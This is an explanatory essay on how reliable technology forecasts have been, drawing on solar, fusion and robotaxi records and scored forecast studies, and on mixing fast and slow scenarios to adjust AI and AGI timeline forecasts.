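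The IEA considered the simplest alternative, extending the trend, and rejected it. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written after its 2018 outlook, it noted that new installations had grown by 27% a year to reach 97 gigawatts in 2017. It thought this growth was unlikely to last because it would far outpace what governments planned to support. Its main scenario had yearly installations falling to about 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Extending the 27% trend gives about 656 gigawatts for 2025, and the actual figure was 605, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The trend was about 8% too high, while the scenario was too low by a factor of six or more.

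Way and colleagues point out that modellers usually call figures like the IEA's "projections" because they don't intend them as forecasts. But the error kept recurring. Koomey observes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected almost no further growth. Fusion forecasts repeatedly erred in the opposite direction, by expecting success too soon.

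Extending a trend can also fail badly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extended solar's long-run growth of 42.5% a year, which put solar at 20% of the world's energy in 2027, though the paper described this as only an extrapolation. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity, which is only part of the world's energy. The 42.5% trend overshot by a wide margin over thirteen years, though the 27% trend worked well over eight.

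Choosing solar as the guide to AI would repeat the journalist's mistake in reverse, because people remember solar for beating its forecasts. The wiki's name for arguments over which cases to use is "reference class tennis". It is fairer to choose a technology by something a forecaster can observe before the outcome, such as its cost trend. Way and colleagues find that most technologies' costs stay roughly flat after inflation, while a small group's fall steadily for decades. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries get about 10% cheaper a year, and transistors have improved by up to 40 or 50% a year.

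These rates are persistent enough to use in forecasts. Researchers made about 6,000 forecasts of the costs of 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the data available at some past date. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. But the method only estimates what something will cost if production grows by a given amount, so forecasters can't use it to predict whether an invention will work.

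AI's measured abilities have improved steadily, just as solar power has steadily become cheaper, while fusion has no cost record because nobody has sold any fusion power. AI's steady record favours extending its trends over the next few years. It doesn't give a date for AGI, because a forecaster would also have to know how far along the trend AGI lies.

### What studies of past forecasts found

Researchers who scored large sets of technology forecasts were less affected by this selection because they didn't start from famous failures. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking made a statistically significant difference. Forecasters who used numerical methods, such as extending a trend, were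 best at predicting when something would happen, while experts giving their opinions were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted wait (a slippage ratio between 0.7 and 1.3). About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead did. By this test, a five-year AGI forecast would succeed if AGI arrived between 3.5 and 6.5 years after the forecast was made.

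Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. Errors in both directions are a reason to widen an AI forecast, giving more weight to both early and late dates, but not to delay it by doubling every predicted wait. However, the comparison probably leaves out forecasts whose event still hasn't happened.

Kott and Perconti (2018) got a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade each from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

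Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the forecasts were scored. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast an unmanned scout vehicle for 2020, but one had passed its trials by 2002. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the technology existed by the forecast date. Under the 30% rule it would fail, because the vehicle arrived 18 years early on a 25-year forecast. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and didn't require armies to have adopted the technology. Their method is a fair test of whether forecasters can predict which technologies will arrive, but a poor test of how well they predict the dates.

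They admit that they didn't count the technologies forecasters failed to predict, which is a more serious gap. All 81 forecasts could have been right and still have left out the most important weapon of 2020.

Older forecasts show the same advantage for computing. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge 100 innovations that two futurists predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. This suggests that forecasts of what AI can do will be better than forecasts of machines in the physical world. That isn't guaranteed, because Fye and colleagues also found above-average accuracy for robots and autonomous machines, and robotaxi companies then missed most of their dates.

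All this evidence has weaknesses. In an essay for Coefficient Giving, a US funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies of how well people forecast decades ahead, and found that these three and another like them shared many of the same limitations. The funder then paid the 2013 study's researchers for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, which was also difficult to learn from. Forecasting tournaments are more careful but cover shorter periods. *How feasible is long range forecasting* suggests that the best forecasters' accuracy may decline "fairly slowly" as they forecast further ahead, but it extrapolates from questions that closed within little more than a year.

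### Company dates and scored probabilities

A date should move a forecast less if the speaker would probably have given it anyway. Suppose you give a start-up's five-year plan a 30% chance of succeeding on time. Its chief executive would announce the date 90% of the time if the plan were on track and 60% of the time if it weren't, because investors want a date in either case. The announcement should raise your probability only to 39%. If the plan were on track, an independent forecaster might have an 80% chance of calling it likely to succeed, compared with 20% if it weren't. A favorable forecast should raise your probability from 30% to 63%.

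Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If they say 60% to sound exciting, they can expect a worse score of 0.30, though the exaggeration can help them raise money.

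*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But participants who did well on the short-run questions didn't lean towards any particular view of long-run risks. A good record on short-run questions is therefore little help in deciding whose AGI date to trust.

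Another problem with AGI forecasts is that nobody can score them until AGI arrives or the forecast dates pass. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks resolved forecasts to test calibration against. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That would remove one source of bias, but ignoring company staff altogether would lose information that outsiders don't have, including how well the companies' unreleased models work.

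Sceptics can be badly calibrated too, as the tournament's superforecasters seem to have been about AI. A grid operator who had planned around the IEA's 2018 scenario would have prepared for about a sixth of the solar panels installed in 2025. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that 85% of about 570 scenarios from 13 models still put renewable costs above its own median forecast. Many of the scenarios overstate even the present cost of solar.

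### Adjusting a three-year forecast

Someone who thinks the robotaxi and fusion records might apply to AI, but isn't sure, can mix two forecasts. Take one with a median of three years, which gives the chance that a milestone arrives within *t* years as

1 − 2^(−t/3)

This formula gives a 50% chance that the milestone happens within three years, and a constant chance of about 21% in each year that it hasn't happened yet. Real forecasts are rarely so regular, but the formula keeps the arithmetic simple.

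If everything takes three times as long, the median is nine years and the formula becomes 1 − 2^(−t/9), which gives a 20.6% chance within three years. Weighting the two versions equally makes the chance within three years 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20.6%, or about 35%.

| Arrives within | Original forecast | Three times as slow | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| 3 years | 50% | 21% | 35% |
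| 5 years | 69% | 32% | 50% |
| 10 years | 90% | 54% | 72% |
| 20 years | 99% | 79% | 89% |

The median moves from three years to five, but the chance of a much longer wait grows proportionally more. The chance that the milestone still hasn't arrived after ten years rises from 10% to 28%, and after 20 years from 1% to 11%. Stretching the original forecast to a five-year median would leave only a 6% chance after 20 years. The mixture gives a higher chance because it keeps a real possibility that the slow version is right.

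The next table shows how the forecast changes with the weight on the slow version and how much slower that version is. Each cell gives the chance that the milestone arrives within three years, then the chance that it still hasn't arrived after ten. The original forecast gives 50% and 10%.

| Weight on the slow version | Twice as slow | Three times as slow | Four times as slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45%, 15% | 43%, 19% | 41%, 21% |
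| 50% | 40%, 21% | 35%, 28% | 33%, 33% |
| 75% | 34%, 26% | 28%, 37% | 24%, 45% |

Even the harshest combination leaves about a one-in-four chance within three years. At a weight of 25%, the choice between a slow version that is two times as slow and one that is four times as slow barely changes the near-term forecast. The choice matters much more at a weight of 75%, and at either weight it matters more for later dates.

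### Different weights for capability and deployment

The same adjustment shouldn't apply to every AI milestone. Take two forecasts from different people, each with a median of three years.

One person predicts a capability, that an AI system will complete month-long software projects in tests. A 25% weight on a version of the forecast in which progress takes twice as long seems reasonable. The weight is low because the system can check its work and try again, and experiments are short and need no permits. Some weight is still needed because the harder parts of long projects are difficult to check and companies could run short of chips, electricity or money. A sharp slowdown in the growth of computing power would roughly double the time needed. With this weight, the chance of reaching the capability within three years becomes 45%, the median moves to 3.5 years, and the chance of waiting more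 than ten years is 15%.

The other person's forecast is about deployment: most accounting firms will have handed half of their work to AI. A 75% weight on a version three times as slow is easier to defend here. Firms have to reorganise, clients have to trust the results, and someone remains liable for mistakes, much as robotaxi companies had to satisfy passengers and regulators after the cars could drive. The companies in the robotaxi table had a median slippage ratio of at least 2.4, and several of their milestones still haven't happened, so three is a fair guess. The original forecast keeps a 25% weight because some AI tools, such as coding agents, have spread very quickly. The chance of the forecast coming true within three years falls to 28%, the median wait becomes 6.7 years, and the chance of waiting more than ten years is 37%.

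The size of the adjustment also depends on who made the forecast. If the capability date came from a chief executive who was raising money, the weight on the slow version could rise from 25% to 50%, which would cut the chance within three years to 40%. An independent forecaster may already have allowed for past delays. Christiano, for example, had lowered his AI forecast after losing his robotaxi bets, so applying the full adjustment to his figure would count the same delays twice.

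Capability forecasts should also allow for AI arriving sooner than expected, since researchers' recent forecasts of its progress in mathematics were much too late. Someone could keep 50% on the original forecast and put 25% on a version that takes twice as long and 25% on one that takes half as long. The chance within three years is then 51%, almost unchanged. But the chance within one year rises from 21% to 22%, and the chance of waiting more than ten years rises from 10% to 13%. This adjustment fits Fye and colleagues' finding that forecasts err in both directions.

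### Are the weights arbitrary?

An obvious objection to a weight of 25% or 75% is that neither figure comes from the records. Kokotajlo criticises people who notice one bias, pick a correction by intuition and call the result an outside view. He gives the example of a forecaster who knows that things take longer than people expect, settles on "2x longer", and admits to needing data. The forecaster has also ignored any biases that run the other way. There is no standard correction to use instead. A Rethink Priorities analysis of how accuracy on forecasting platforms changes with how far ahead people forecast was intended to help them notice common errors, not to supply a formula for adjusting long-term forecasts.

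The weights are indeed judgements, but so is leaving a forecast alone, which puts zero weight on the slow version, or doubling every date, which puts 100% on it. Writing the weight down lets other people see where they disagree. Someone who accepts the 25% for software but thinks chip shortages would slow progress fourfold can find the resulting change in the table. The exact weight also may not affect a decision. A government that would start preparing for any milestone with a 20% chance of arriving within three years would prepare under all nine combinations.

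The forecaster can also correct the weights as time passes, but only slowly. Suppose they start with 50% on the version that is three times as slow. If the milestone hasn't arrived after three years, that weight should rise to 61%, because the chance of that was 79% under the slow version and 50% under the original. If it still hasn't arrived after six years, the weight should be 72%. Two people who started at 25% and 75% would still be far apart by then, at 46% and 88%.

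Forecasters can settle the question sooner by tracking earlier signs. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. If they keep doing so, they will be about ten times as long in November 2027 as they were in November 2026. If progress is three times as slow, each doubling will take almost 11 months, and they will be only about twice as long. That difference is large enough to detect within a year, even though any single measurement may be off by a factor of two. For the accounting forecast, the equivalent would be a yearly count of the hours firms bill for work that AI now does, and a forecaster could say in advance what count to expect under each version.
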